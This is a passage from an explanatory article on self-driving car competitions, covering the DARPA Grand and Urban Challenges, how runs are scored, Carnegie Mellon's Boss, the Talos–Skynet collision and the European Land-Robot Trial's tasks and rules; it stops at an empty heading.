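# Benchmark competitions for self-driving cars since the DARPA Urban Challenge

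## Why driving contests were set up and how they score a run

A benchmark competition for self-driving cars is a public event in which several teams send driverless vehicles over the same course under the same rules, and officials record how far and how well each one drives. DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, held the first long-distance competition in the Mojave Desert in 2004. Armies, carmakers, universities and an electronics retailer have since organised others on military training grounds, roads and race tracks and, more recently, in simulators. Some of these events exist mainly to attract people to the problem of autonomous driving. They also address an old complaint among roboticists that nobody could tell whose vehicle was better.

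The complaint was justified. By the mid-1990s research cars were covering long distances on ordinary roads, and *Computer Vision for Autonomous Vehicles* (Janai, Güney and colleagues, 2017) describes two of the drives. A team from the European research programme PROMETHEUS went from Munich to Odense in Denmark, at up to 175 km/h, with about 95% autonomous driving. Two American researchers went from Washington to San Diego with a computer doing 98% of the steering while a person controlled the speed. These percentages don't show which car performed better, because the roads and speeds differed and the second figure covers only steering.

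In *Robot Competitions*, the roboticist Behnke (2006) wrote that a robotics laboratory usually picks its own tasks, solves them on its own premises with its own robot, and often shows a film of the result. Behnke called this "proof by video" and likened it to proof by example, because a robot that works once on film may not work every time, or under slightly less controlled conditions. The organisers of the European Land-Robot Trial (ELROB), a contest for outdoor ground robots, made the same complaint in the same words in *Results of the European Land Robot Trial and Their Usability for Benchmarking* (Schneider and Wildermuth, 2011), which cites Behnke for the remedy of holding a contest.

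Contests take choices away from the laboratory. Organisers fix the task, the place and the hour, and each team has to turn up with a robot that works then. To show that the resulting rankings mean something, Behnke cites robot football, where a team from Osaka had just won the overall humanoid prize for the third year running. That would be unlikely if luck decided the games. One team in one league is thin evidence, but it is the right kind. *Benchmarking*, from the robot-contest project RoCKIn, sets a stricter standard by defining benchmarking as measurement by a method that is repeatable, reproducible, accurate and as objective as possible. Contests do better on objectivity than on repeatability, since a vehicle may get only one or two runs.

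Behnke also saw a drawback to contests. They test the whole robot, so it is often unclear which component made one vehicle beat another. Bad perception, a wrong decision or a faulty actuator can each send a vehicle off the road. He wanted separate tests for subsystems, and he wanted organisers to make teams publish how their robots worked. *Robotics competitions as benchmarks for AI research* raises a different concern, that the parts of a contest the public enjoys may add little to science and a strong benchmark may be dull to watch.

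### The two desert races

DARPA held a race for military reasons. Congress had set a goal of making a third of the army's operational ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. In its report to Congress, DARPA (2006) argued that a prize would reach people outside the existing research community, and that a race would let officials compare many technologies directly. It also argued that a race forces teams to make a whole vehicle work reliably at a realistic speed, whereas ordinary research can stop at one component.

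The first Grand Challenge, on 13 March 2004, offered $1 million to the fastest vehicle that could cross 142 miles of desert (some sources round this to 150) in under ten hours. Fifteen vehicles tried, and none won the prize. The best, Carnegie Mellon University's Sandstorm, covered 7.32 miles, about 5% of the course. The university's *No team finishes DARPA’s Grand Challenge, but look how far they’ve come* attributes the end of the run to an error of six inches on a tight bend, where the outside tyres went over the edge of the road.

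DARPA doubled the prize money and tried again on 8 October 2005, over 132 miles. To narrow the field of 195 applicants, it asked each team for a five-minute video, sent staff to watch 118 of the vehicles drive a standard 200-metre course, and then put 43 through an eight-day qualifying event. The organisers later reported that video scores correlated significantly with performance in the desert, but gave no figure. When trained people mark it against fixed criteria, proof by video may be better evidence than Behnke allowed.

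Twenty-three vehicles started. Stanley, a Volkswagen Touareg from Stanford University, won in 6 hours 53 minutes, about 11 minutes ahead of the next vehicle. All but one vehicle beat the best distance of 2004, but the median vehicle covered only 26 miles, a fifth of the course.

Sources disagree on whether four or five vehicles finished, depending on whether they count TerraMax, a very large truck built by the Oshkosh Truck Corporation. TerraMax had covered about 80 miles by sunset, when officials stopped it for the safety of the crew following it. They left it in the desert overnight with its engine running and restarted it at sunrise, and it reached the end of the course. Its average speed of 10.2 mph implies nearly 13 hours of driving, well over the ten-hour limit. Badue, Guidolini and colleagues (2019), in *Self-Driving Cars*, count only the four vehicles that met the limit, whereas Janai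 and colleagues count all five that reached the end. DARPA ranked TerraMax fifth in its results, but its conclusion refers to four vehicles finishing within ten hours. If finishing means completing the whole course under the contest's rules, including the time limit, four vehicles finished.

### What the vehicle has to do

A driving system has to do five jobs: sense its surroundings, work out where it is, predict what other road users will do, plan a path, and control the steering, throttle and brakes to follow it. *Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006) describes one example in detail, the car of the same name. Five lidars on the roof, which measured distances with laser pulses and returned a cloud of 3D points, covered the ground up to 25 metres ahead. A camera extended the view of the road, and radar could detect large obstacles up to 200 metres away. The software estimated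 the car's location 100 times a second from satellite positioning, motion sensors and wheel speeds. A planner then chose a path and a speed, and controllers turned these into commands to the steering, throttle and brakes up to 20 times a second.

Prediction is missing from that account because the race did not require it. When a fast vehicle caught a slow one, DARPA paused the slow one, and the other drove round it as a stationary obstacle. Route planning is missing because each team received a file two hours before the start with 2,935 waypoints, the map coordinates to drive through, and a speed limit and corridor width for each stretch. The vehicles mostly had to find the road and avoid obstacles at speed. DARPA called the race in large measure a software contest, since every vehicle that started was mechanically able to finish. The organisers' choices thus determined which of the five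 jobs the contest measured. DARPA added traffic in the Urban Challenge of 2007.

### Who is driving

To compare two runs, one needs to know how much of the driving a person did. ELROB's *Concept & Rules* (2025) defines this most clearly, using three modes of operation. Each team declares its mode when it applies, and the judges check the claim and correct it if necessary. The modes differ in what the operator may do. The operator stays at a control station and cannot see the whole course. In all three modes, a second team member, the technical assistant, accompanies the vehicle and can halt it at once with a remote emergency stop.

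- **Fully autonomous.** The vehicle drives itself, and the operator may neither steer it nor watch over it during the run, not even passively on a screen. The technical assistant may halt it in an emergency but may not drive it. The team loads the mission data before the start and collects the results at the end.
- **Supervised autonomous.** The vehicle drives itself while a person watches and may take over at any time. By agreement with the organisers, a safety driver may sit inside.
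- **Tele-operated.** A person steers the vehicle from a distance throughout, and nobody may be on board.

The differences matter because a tele-operated vehicle relies on a human's perception and judgement. It may well complete a course that a fully autonomous vehicle cannot, and we would learn very little from that about the software of either.

Competitions also define full autonomy differently. At ELROB, a fully autonomous vehicle that signals a problem it cannot handle may get help from its team, but this counts against it in the evaluation. DARPA allowed no manual help in 2005. Its crews followed each vehicle and could stop it in an emergency, but they could not steer it. TerraMax did take on five gallons of diesel during its long run, which DARPA mentioned as an exception to its claim that nobody had intervened. ELROB now forbids refuelling during a trial.

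### Five things to count

Contests differ a great deal in their scoring, but nearly everything they score falls under one of five quantities.

The simplest measure is distance completed. It must be counted as progress along the course, because a vehicle driving in circles also covers ground. In the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, vehicles that did not finish were ranked by distance, from 81 miles down to 1.

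To score a run by time, organizers must decide when the clock runs. DARPA started vehicles five minutes apart, so it could not rank them by order of arrival. Instead, it used the emergency-stop system to record each vehicle's travel time separately. ELROB also counts the time spent handling data before and after the drive.

Rule violations include leaving the course, hitting obstacles and, on roads, breaking traffic law. Organisers can deduct points, add time or disqualify the vehicle. In the desert contests, a vehicle that strayed far outside its corridor risked disqualification.

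An intervention is any time during a run when a person takes control of the vehicle or helps it. Organisers may count interventions or time them, and the choice can change the ranking. A run with one ten-minute intervention beats a run with ten interventions of a few seconds each if they are counted, but loses to it if they are timed. ELROB separately times interventions by the operator at the control station and by the technical assistant beside the vehicle.

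The last quantity covers side tasks, which are jobs other than driving. The most common side task at ELROB is finding objects along the route and reporting their positions, and false reports count against the team. The desert races had no side tasks.

Kilometres, minutes and rescues are hard to combine into one score because they have no common unit, so someone has to decide how many kilometres a rescue is worth. In this invented example, two vehicles attempt a 10 km course and the organisers have set the points in the last column.

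| Quantity | Vehicle A | Vehicle B | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 10 km | 7 km | +10 per km |
| Time | 50 min | 60 min | −0.5 per minute |
| Rule violations | 2 | 1 | −5 each |
| Interventions | 4 | 0 | −2 each |
| Objects found | 1 | 3 | +2 each |
| **Total** | **59** | **41** | |

Vehicle A wins comfortably when the penalty for an intervention is 2 points. If the penalty rises to 10 and everything else, including the driving, stays the same, A drops to 27, B stays at 41, and B wins. B leads whenever the penalty is more than 6.5 points. An organiser who wants machines that get supplies through, with help if need be, has reason to prefer the lower penalty, while one who wants machines that nobody has to attend to has reason to prefer the higher one. Under DARPA's 2005 rules neither vehicle would have won anything, because A had help and B stopped short of the finish.

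More seriously, the invented formula can reward giving up because it simply subtracts time. A vehicle that never leaves the start scores zero, while one that crawls 2 km in an hour without an error scores 20 − 30 = −10. DARPA avoided this by using time to rank only the vehicles that had completed the course. A rule that puts one quantity strictly ahead of another doesn't have to set how many minutes a mile is worth, but it discards information, since a vehicle that stops a mile short ranks below every vehicle that finishes, however slowly.

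### The contests, 2004 to 2026

Badue and colleagues' list of contests is a useful starting point, but some of its entries end too early. It gives 2013 as the last year of China's Intelligent Vehicle Future Challenge, probably because the article it cites for that contest dates from 2014, but the contest was still running in 2017. It also includes only one Hyundai contest, in 2010, although the company has held more since.

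ELROB must have been held yearly at first and roughly every two years later. The Leuven event of June 2011 was already the sixth, according to the announcement by ELROB (2011), and the 2026 event was the thirteenth by the count in armasuisse's *European Land Robot Trial (ELROB) 2026* (2026). However, *ELROB 2026* (2026), from Fraunhofer FKIE, the German institute that organises the trial, describes it as taking place every two years since 2006.

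Two of the entries below, VIAC and PROUD, were long drives by a single Italian laboratory, VisLab, with no competitors and so no ranking. They belong with the contests because they took a vehicle off the laboratory's test ground and onto public roads.

| Event | Organiser | Place | Vehicles | Years held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA Grand Challenge | DARPA | Mojave Desert, USA | Full-size cars and trucks | 2004, 2005 |
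| European Land-Robot Trial (ELROB) | Fraunhofer FKIE | Changing sites, mostly in Germany, Austria and Switzerland | Ground robots of many sizes | 2006 to 2026 (13 trials); next in 2028 |
| DARPA Urban Challenge | DARPA | Former air force base, Victorville, California | Full-size cars and trucks | 2007 |
| Carolo-Cup | Technical University of Braunschweig | Braunschweig, Germany | Model cars | From 2008 |
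| Intelligent Vehicle Future Challenge | National Natural Science Foundation of China | Xi'an at first, later Changshu and elsewhere | Full-size cars | 2009 to at least 2017 |
| Autonomous Vehicle Competition | SparkFun Electronics | Colorado, USA | Small home-built vehicles | 2009 to at least 2017 |
| Hyundai's autonomous driving contests | Hyundai Motor Group | South Korea | Full-size cars | From 2010 |
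| VisLab Intercontinental Autonomous Challenge (VIAC) | VisLab | Italy to China | Electric vans | 2010 |
| Grand Cooperative Driving Challenge | TNO (Dutch research organisation) and partners | Helmond, Netherlands | Full-size cars and trucks | 2011, 2016 |
| PROUD | VisLab | Parma, Italy | One full-size car | 2013 |
| CARLA Autonomous Driving Challenge | Developers of the CARLA simulator | Online | Simulated cars | From 2019 |
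| Indy Autonomous Challenge | Energy Systems Network | Indianapolis, later other tracks | Full-size racing cars | From 2021 |
| Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League | ASPIRE | Abu Dhabi | Full-size racing cars | From 2024 |

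## The DARPA Urban Challenge of 2007

On 1 May 2006, less than seven months after the second desert race, DARPA (2006) announced an Urban Challenge for 3 November 2007. Driverless vehicles would carry out simulated military supply missions in a mock town. They would have to cover 60 miles in under six hours, obey traffic law, and handle traffic circles, busy junctions and merging without human help.

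DARPA also paid for some of the development, which it had not done before. Teams could apply for up to $1 million each, in return for limited government rights to the technology. Teams without a grant could still enter, and received $50,000 for reaching the qualifying event and $100,000 for reaching the final. Five of the six vehicles that completed the course came from teams with grants. DARPA gave the grants to the teams with the best proposals, so this result doesn't show that the money made the difference.

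### The course and the two files

The course was on the former George Air Force Base in Victorville, California, mostly on the streets of its old housing area, with a few dirt roads. Eleven robots drove at the same time, among Ford Tauruses with safety cages and professional drivers. As in 2005, a chase car followed each robot, and its driver could pause the robot or shut it down by radio. The winning team's paper, *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2008), puts the number of human-driven cars at about 50, but that looks like a count of every vehicle on the road. DARPA's archived account of the day lists 30 Tauruses and just over 50 vehicles in all, which is consistent with one chase car for each of the 11 robots.

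Each vehicle had three missions. *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008) explains that the missions differed from team to team but that DARPA meant them to total the same distance. Each mission consisted of six or seven shorter trips, each ending with a lap of an oval road called the Main Circuit, which let officials mark progress. Between missions the vehicle returned to the finishing area, where its team could reposition it. The three missions totaled about 55 miles, a little less than DARPA had announced.

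Teams received two files. The first mapped the roads, lanes, junctions and parking spaces in GPS coordinates. According to DARPA, teams received it on 1 November, two days before the race, but Fletcher and colleagues say they received it 24 hours before. The second file listed the checkpoints that the vehicle had to visit, in order, and teams got it five minutes before their vehicle launched. As DARPA pointed out, nobody could know the route in advance, but a day or two with the map was long enough to prepare for the roads.

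After the race, the leading teams said they had used that time to load extra GPS points along the course into their vehicles, according to MIT Technology Review's *MIT Comes in Fourth at Urban Challenge, Plays by Different Rules* (2007). The team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had not realised that DARPA would allow this. It had expected poor GPS reception, so its Land Rover, Talos, navigated mainly with cameras, radar and lidar. Talos had more sensors and more computing power than any other vehicle on the course, and it came fourth. The contest thus partly measured how well a team could prepare a map.

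### From 89 teams to 11

Eighty-nine teams applied. DARPA read their technical papers and sent staff to visit 53 of the teams, whose vehicles had to pass stopped cars and handle simple junctions. It then chose 36 teams for an eight-day qualifying event at Victorville in late October, and 35 took part.

The event had three test areas. In Area A, vehicles had to repeatedly merge into and turn across a loop of two-way traffic, between concrete barriers set at the edge of the lane. They had to judge the gaps between moving cars and go without undue delay, and for many of them this was the hardest test. Traffic drivers sounded their horns to alert officials to aggressive driving. Robots hit only one traffic car during the whole event. Area B was a 2.8-mile circuit without moving traffic, where vehicles had to keep to their lane, pass parked cars and obstacles, and park in an assigned space between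 two cars. Area C had four-way stops, where vehicles go in the order they arrive, followed by roadblocks that forced a U-turn and a new route.

A vehicle could make mistakes and still qualify. The Stanford Racing Team's *Race Log* records an error by its car, Junior, in every area. Junior failed in Area A because a software bug made it wait too long before turning left into an empty road. DARPA let it repeat the test. DARPA's director, Tony Tether, called the test a success after Junior drove three clean laps in a little over three minutes.

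Carnegie Mellon's car, Boss, had trouble in every area too. In Area A it stopped for about 20 seconds and then crossed the centre line, because the team had drawn some lanes wrongly and the software predicted that other cars were about to enter Boss's lane. In Area C it raised a cloud of dust while backing off a kerb, then got stuck for about a minute because the software registered the dust as an obstacle. DARPA nevertheless ranked Boss first and gave it pole position.

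DARPA had planned to take 20 teams to the final. It took 11, mainly because people would be driving among the robots.

### Time, penalties and judgement

The Urban Challenge was a timed race in which vehicles lost time for bad driving. Nuit Blanche's *Small summary of what DARPA's Urban Challenge entails* (2007), a blog post, reproduces DARPA's headings for assessing vehicles, which include staying in lane, stopping at stop lines, excess delay, collisions, following distance and precedence at junctions. Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* reports that there were 150 officials, each with the 2007 California Driver Handbook.

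Officials added up each vehicle's mission times, leaving out pauses it had not caused, and added penalties for violations, delays and dangerous driving. The adjusted total had to be under six hours. Scoring required judgement about whether a manoeuvre was dangerous and which vehicle had caused a pause. DARPA staff reviewed the data overnight and announced the final ranking the next morning, but they never published the adjusted scores.

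| Place | Vehicle | Team | Base vehicle | Time | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Boss | Tartan Racing (Carnegie Mellon, General Motors and partners) | Chevrolet Tahoe | 4 h 10 min | $2 million |
| 2 | Junior | Stanford | Volkswagen Passat | 4 h 29 min | $1 million |
| 3 | Odin | VictorTango (Virginia Tech) | Ford Escape hybrid | 4 h 37 min | $500,000 |
| 4 | Talos | MIT | Land Rover LR3 | About 6 h | None |
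| – | Little Ben | Ben Franklin Racing (University of Pennsylvania and Lehigh University) | Toyota Prius | Over 6 h | None |
| – | Skynet | Cornell | Chevrolet Tahoe | Over 6 h | None |

DARPA had doubled the second and third prizes since its first announcement. Six vehicles crossed the finish line, as DARPA says, but *Autonomous Driving in Traffic* (Urmson, Baker and colleagues, 2009) reports that Talos, Little Ben and Skynet each needed some human intervention to do so. If finishing means completing the course under the rules, only the three prize-winners finished.

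Boss averaged 14.0 mph while it was free to drive, and its team calculated from simulation that the course allowed an average of at most 16.3 mph. Junior averaged 13.7 mph and briefly reached 30 mph. The 2% difference between their average speeds does not explain the difference of nearly 8% in their reported times. Stanford logged only 4 hours 5 minutes in run mode for Junior, less than Boss's winning time, which leaves about 24 minutes of Junior's reported time unexplained. Those minutes could be penalties, or pauses for which officials held Junior responsible, but one cannot tell without the scores. It is therefore unclear how much of Boss's lead came from driving faster and how much from driving more correctly.

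#### Who crossed the line first

The sources also contradict each other about which car finished first. According to DARPA's current page, Boss crossed the line first, at 1:43 p.m., and Junior followed 19 minutes later. According to DARPA's archived account, Junior crossed first, at 1:43, and Boss followed a minute later. The archived version is almost certainly right, because Stanford's team wrote in its log at 5:19 that afternoon, before anyone had announced a result, that Junior had been first across the line but not first to start.

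The 19 minutes are a difference in time taken, but the current page seems to present them as the gap between arrival times. As in 2005, the vehicles left one by one, and officials paused them for different lengths of time. Junior's driving and its 11 pauses add up to 5 hours 23 minutes, so it must have started by about 8:20. Boss had pole position and should have started early, but its GPS receivers lost their signal just before launch. The team traced the problem to a giant television screen near the start, and Boss left only after officials had switched it off. Because it started later, Boss could arrive a minute after Junior and still win by 19 minutes.

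### How Boss worked

Boss carried 17 sensors. The main one, a lidar on the roof, scanned in every direction to a range of about 70 metres. Two pods above the front doors each held a lidar and a radar and could swivel to cover side roads. The team drove the car for more than 3,000 km in tests and kept a playbook that described how the car should behave in over 250 situations, from an ordinary stop sign to a jammed junction.

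#### World model

The software maintained a road map with traffic rules, Boss's position on the map, a grid of fixed obstacles, and a list of moving vehicles. A parked car and a car waiting at a junction look alike to a lidar, so the software used their past motion to tell them apart. It flagged an object as having moved after about 0.4 seconds of motion, and cleared the flag only after the object had stood still for about ten seconds. A car that had just pulled up at a stop line therefore still counted as traffic. The software also predicted each moving vehicle's path over the next few seconds, assuming that vehicles on a road follow their lanes.

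GPS alone could not keep Boss in its lane. The best correction signals made it accurate to 10 cm, but a little overhanging foliage could interrupt them, and restoring them took about half an hour. Lasers aimed at the road detected the painted lines, and the software shifted Boss's estimated position until the lines matched the map. During the final, the estimated error exceeded half a metre for more than 16 minutes and peaked at 2.5 metres, enough to put a car in the wrong lane.

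#### Route planning

Boss's software converted DARPA's map into a network of waypoints joined by stretches of lane, and gave each stretch a weight based mostly on the time needed to drive it. It then computed the route with the lowest total weight from every waypoint to the next checkpoint, so if Boss missed a turn, it already had the best route from its new position.

Roadblocks needed more care, because a block may disappear. When Boss found one, the software added a penalty to the cost of that stretch and let it shrink over time:

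c = p × 2^(−a/h)

Here p is the starting penalty, a is the time since Boss last observed the block, and h is the time the penalty takes to halve. As an invented example, suppose the penalty starts at 16 minutes and halves every 10 minutes. After 20 minutes it is 4 minutes, so if the only detour adds 5 minutes, Boss goes back to see whether the road is open.

#### Rules at junctions

Tracking cars at a four-way stop to record their order of arrival proved unreliable because the sensors sometimes lost a car for an instant. During a DARPA visit in June 2007, MIT's software lost a waiting car, detected it again, treated it as a new arrival, and sent MIT's own car, Talos, out of turn.

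Boss's software decided when the car could go at a junction by timing arrivals at the stop lines. It drew a zone around each line, reaching three metres back along the lane, and recorded when a car's front bumper first entered. If the car disappeared from view, the software kept the zone marked as occupied for a moment. Boss could go when its own zone had the earliest time and the junction was clear. To handle near-simultaneous arrivals, the software shifted the recorded times by half a second in favour of cars on the right.

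Joining or crossing traffic that does not stop requires a gap. To cross a lane, Boss needed this much time:

T_required = T_action + T_delay + T_spacing

The time gap Boss required was the sum of the time to complete the manoeuvre from a standstill, the longest delay in its own system, and a safety margin. For merging into a lane, the first term was the time to reach the speed of the traffic if that was longer. The software estimated when each approaching car would arrive by dividing its distance by a deliberately high estimate of its speed. Suppose Boss needs 5 seconds for the manoeuvre, half a second for delay and 1 second of margin, which is 6.5 seconds in all. A car 80 metres away at 13 metres per second (about 30 mph) will arrive in 6.2 seconds, so Boss waits. From 100 metres away, the car will take 7.7 seconds, and Boss may go once the gap has stayed open for a full second.

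#### Motion planning

On a road, the software set a row of target points across the lane's centre line, a fixed distance ahead. It used a model of what the car could physically do to compute two paths to each target, one smooth and one that began with a sharp turn. Then it scored the paths for closeness to obstacles, distance from the centre line and smoothness, and followed the best one.

Car parks have no lanes to follow, so Boss used a slower planner there, which searched backwards from the parking space through combinations of position, heading and speed. It produced a rough plan quickly, improved it while time allowed, and repaired it when Boss detected new obstacles. The planner could also get Boss out of awkward positions on the road, and the error-recovery system relied heavily on it.

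#### Recovering from errors

Boss's recovery system tried cautious manoeuvres first and riskier ones if they failed. In a blocked lane, it aimed for a point 20 metres ahead, then for points farther on, then backed the car up 10 metres for a different view and tried again. After that it could order a U-turn. If Boss had not moved a metre in five minutes, the software picked a random nearby spot and drove the car there.

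Boss needed error recovery 17 times in the final. The first recovery step resolved all but three cases, usually without onlookers noticing. In one of the three, Boss was queueing at a stop line when the car in front pulled away. Because of a bug, the planner still listed that car as an obstacle, so Boss stayed where it was, then made a U-turn and took a route that was 2.7 km longer. Urmson and colleagues call the recovery system a key element of the win. They estimate that a remote human helper, which the rules did not allow, would have saved about 15 minutes.

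### The collision of Talos and Skynet

Urmson and colleagues count one collision between vehicles in the final. Fletcher and colleagues, who went through the webcast and the vehicles' logs, found two collisions and five close calls. Talos was involved in five of these seven incidents, though having its complete logs may have made them easier to find. About three hours into the race, Talos touched Caroline, a German team's car from Braunschweig. The better-known collision, between Talos and Cornell's Skynet, happened an hour and a half later at the entrance to the Main Circuit. Members of both teams wrote the study, and they are frank about their own vehicles.

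Skynet reached the bend first and had trouble with it. Its software had built the lane by joining DARPA's waypoints with straight lines, which cut off part of the curve, and concrete barriers took up much of what remained. The planner was restricted to this narrow lane, so small errors in the measured position of a barrier ruled out every path, and Skynet kept braking. Then the software registered an obstacle that did not exist. It deleted the obstacle about two seconds later, but by then the planner had classified the road as blocked. Skynet reversed, drove forward, stopped again, and stopped applying its lane limits. A rule against endless manoeuvring prevented it from reversing a second time, so it waited.

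Talos was behind Skynet's chase car and should have queued there. A bug had made the lane in its internal map three metres too wide on the left, so Talos drove past the chase car to the stop line. Its software checked for traffic, found none moving, and planned a path around Skynet.

MIT's software classified objects as static or moving, without trying to recognise vehicles. It counted an object as moving only above 3 metres per second, because a wall or a parked car can appear to move as the sensor goes past it. Talos kept out of the space ahead of moving objects but could pass close in front of static ones. As Talos drew alongside, Skynet found its path clear and moved off at 1.5 metres per second, half the threshold. Meanwhile, Talos was turning right across the front of Skynet to line up with its lane.

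Skynet's software didn't react either. Talos was outside Skynet's lane, so the planner ignored it, and the lasers on that side could not measure its speed. Skynet began to track Talos as a moving object only one second before impact. Talos lost its planned path about half a second before impact and was still moving at 1.5 metres per second when the cars touched. Neither car suffered more than scrapes, and both completed the course. Tether said afterwards that officials had not determined who was at fault.

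Fletcher and colleagues regard the causes, apart from the bug in the lane map, as hard trade-offs. MIT's high threshold kept phantom traffic out of the plan but left slow vehicles without any prediction of where they would go next. Cornell's method could track slower objects but sometimes detected ones that did not exist. The qualifying event also contributed, because both teams had tuned their cars to get into their lane quickly, which was vital in the oncoming traffic of Area A. The road at the entrance to the Main Circuit was one-way, so the cars had no need to hurry, but both squeezed towards the same lane.

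### Why the other five dropped out

Almost half the field was out by mid-morning. TerraMax, a truck that had also raced in 2005, went off course in a car park, and officials stopped it just before it would have hit the old commissary building. Knight Rider, from the University of Central Florida, ran off the road into a carport. AnnieWAY, from Karlsruhe, froze at the entrance to a traffic circle, and XAV-250, from the company team Intelligent Vehicle Systems, froze at a junction. Caroline retired shortly after its collision with Talos.

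Boss, though robust, also came close to getting stuck for good and escaped partly through luck. As it met an oncoming robot, its software misjudged the angle of a vehicle and the car swerved towards a concrete wall. Just then, DARPA paused the whole course because of an event elsewhere. When the pause ended, Boss was so close to the wall that its planner could find no safe way out, and it stood for about a minute turning its wheels. Its estimated position then drifted sideways by about 2 cm, which was just enough for it to drive on.

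The officials' pauses could create hazards too. In one case they stopped Knight Rider in a right-hand lane, expecting Little Ben to continue past it on the left. Little Ben had already checked that lane and begun to move into it, but officials paused Little Ben in time.

### What the course left out

Urmson and colleagues acknowledge that the event did not fully represent daily driving. There were no pedestrians, traffic lights, hostile drivers or bumper-to-bumper traffic. The weather was fine, and nobody drove faster than about 30 mph. The human drivers were professionals who knew which cars were robots, but they still missed being able to make eye contact, and some began watching a robot's front wheels for a sign of what it would do.

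The software reflected these omissions. Boss did not need to read stop signs, because its map showed where the stop lines were. It also did not need to recognise what kind of object it was looking at. Its software treated anything in a lane or car park that had recently moved as a vehicle, which works only if no pedestrians cross the road. Even on the air base, this definition made Boss wait as long behind a barrel as behind a stopped car.

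## How the European Land-Robot Trial sets and scores its tasks

ELROB gives each team its map when its run begins, whereas teams in the Urban Challenge had a day or two to study the map of the roads. Much of the ground at ELROB is woodland, grass and dirt track. The organisers want to know what robots could do for an army fairly soon, so they invite manufacturers as well as universities and offer no prize money. DARPA, by contrast, offered millions of dollars to attract people who might solve a problem that no one had yet solved.

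### Who runs it and for whom

The Fraunhofer institute FKIE organises ELROB on behalf of the German armed forces. According to Fraunhofer FKIE's *Field trials for the elite of European military robotics*, the aim is to show how well the available robots perform, especially for use by those forces. The idea came out of a NATO working group on unmanned systems. Its founder, Frank Schneider of FKIE, told Kolb (2026), in *ELROB is undoubtedly the hub of unmanned military land robotics in Europe*, that the group took its results to the German Army's command staff and recommended a demonstration event.

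Prospective users help to design the tasks. For the 2026 event, Fraunhofer FKIE had support from the German Army's development office and the armed forces' procurement office, and a NATO research group proposes rules. This keeps the tasks close to what soldiers need, but it also means that the tasks change, so scores from different years can't be compared directly. *European Land Robotic Trial 2008 (ELROB)*, by Brueggemann, Röhling and colleagues, reports that the 2008 tasks were much harder than earlier ones because the German Army had defined new requirements, and that the organisers expected some teams to fail. In the mule task, where a robot shuttles between two camps, the camps were about 1 km apart in 2012 and about 300 metres apart in 2026.

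The organisers are not entirely independent of the contest. Schneider has sat on the jury, including in 2007, 2010 and 2026, and FKIE entered its own team in two of the 2016 tasks, neither of them a transport task. FKIE also competed in 2014, when it kept its organisers and competitors separate. The judges mostly record times, distances and counts, which limits the room for favouritism.

### Trial or competition

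ELROB's *Concept & Rules* (2009) states, "The event is not a competition but a TRIAL!", and ELROB's *Concept & Rules* (2010) repeats the sentence. The organisers' page for ELROB 2010 also rejects the idea of a "battle of competitors". The draft rules for 2026, however, describe ELROB as a robotics competition. The Swiss hosts still called it a trial. Kolb (2026) wrote in *European Land Robot Trial (ELROB)*, two months before the event, that it was a trial or suitability test, and armasuisse repeated this on the opening day.

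It seems fair to call ELROB a competition, because its organisers have long ranked the teams. They published first, second and third places for ELROB 2007, and the 2009 scoring sheet ends with a formula for each team's position. But Brueggemann and colleagues explain that ELROB puts less emphasis on rankings and offers several tasks instead of one, which encourages teams to explore the limits of their systems. The main differences from DARPA's contests are that teams choose their tasks, may get more than one attempt, and win no money.

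ELROB has also opened to teams from outside Europe. In 2009 and 2010, every team leader had to be a European citizen, and teams supported by a non-European government could not enter. ELROB also had a civil and a military version in those years. The 2026 event was military and drew teams from the United States and Canada.

### The tasks

Three of ELROB's tasks are mainly about driving.

In the convoy task, a driverless vehicle follows one driven by a person. The 2026 version required at least two vehicles, only one of them manned, each able to carry 1,500 kg. According to Fraunhofer FKIE's *Europe's robotics elite will meet in Thun in 2026*, they had to make a delivery to a warehouse up to six kilometres away as quickly and autonomously as possible. Each team received map points to visit in a fixed order and had to cope with gaps in satellite reception.

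Soldiers on foot carry ever heavier loads, and the mule task is meant for robots that could take some of the weight. ELROB's *Transport*, the 2026 task description, divides the task into two phases. In the first, which ELROB calls the teach-in, the vehicle learns the way by following a person on foot from camp P1 to camp P2. At P2 the guide gives a command, and the vehicle then shuttles alone between the camps as often as it can. It must at least return to P1 and make one more round trip. The vehicle must be able to carry 150 kg, and the task lasts about 30 minutes, including the final data transfer. At a steady walking pace of 5 km/h, a vehicle would cover the 300 metres between the camps about eight times in 30 minutes.

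A vehicle that cannot follow a person may use a map and the coordinate of P2 instead, but the team receives a "significant penalty". The penalty makes sense if the user is a soldier who wants to show a robot the way without typing in coordinates.

*ELROB 2018 Convoy and Mule of Team MuCAR* describes how one team's vehicles did both tasks. For the convoy, several programs tracked the vehicle in front, a filter merged their results into one estimate, and a planner computed a path close to the leader's that the follower could physically drive. For the mule task, the software tracked the guide with either lidar or depth cameras. During the shuttling, it modelled the surroundings in case someone had blocked the remembered route.

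The third driving task, autonomous navigation, began in 2007 as "autonomous reconnaissance", which the organisers added on request for vehicles too large for the other tasks. The course had an urban route of about 3 km and a rural one of about 2 km. For each route, teams got at most ten GPS points, which the organisers described as "blurred and fuzzy". The urban route averaged at best one point every 300 metres, compared with about one every 70 metres in DARPA's 2005 desert race. Because the points were sparse and inexact, the vehicle had to find the road between them. By 2010 the task was called "movements". It was not on the programme in 2026.

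The other tasks cover less distance and involve more searching or handling. Robots scout and map open country or buildings, find dummies that represent wounded people and bring them back, or look for unexploded munitions. In earlier years they also searched for intruders around a camp.

### A run under the 2026 rules

The organisers publish a general description of each task when they announce the event and a detailed one about three months before it. Teams may not inspect the ground beforehand, except in the mule task, where the organisers show the guides the way from P1 to P2. Teams receive the map and waypoints on site, and their run is timed from that moment. It would therefore be much harder to prepare extra GPS points like those that leading teams loaded before the Urban Challenge.

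#### Shared sensor data

Instead of an inspection, a team can request recordings, called Common Shared Data Sets, that the organisers made on the trial area with common types of sensor. These become available no more than a year before the event, in the standard log format of the Robot Operating System, a widely used software framework for robots. Recordings from past events are also available. A team with little equipment or no training ground can use the recordings to try its software on realistic input.

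A team that uses the recordings must publish the data its own vehicle collects at the event, which is then added to the pool. The organisers enforce this by handing out the recordings on request instead of posting them openly. Schneider and Wildermuth (2015) list exchangeable datasets, along with standard interfaces and data formats, among ELROB's major aims. Despite the ban on inspection, a team that has studied the recordings knows something about the terrain, but not where the obstacles will be.

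#### Position and radio

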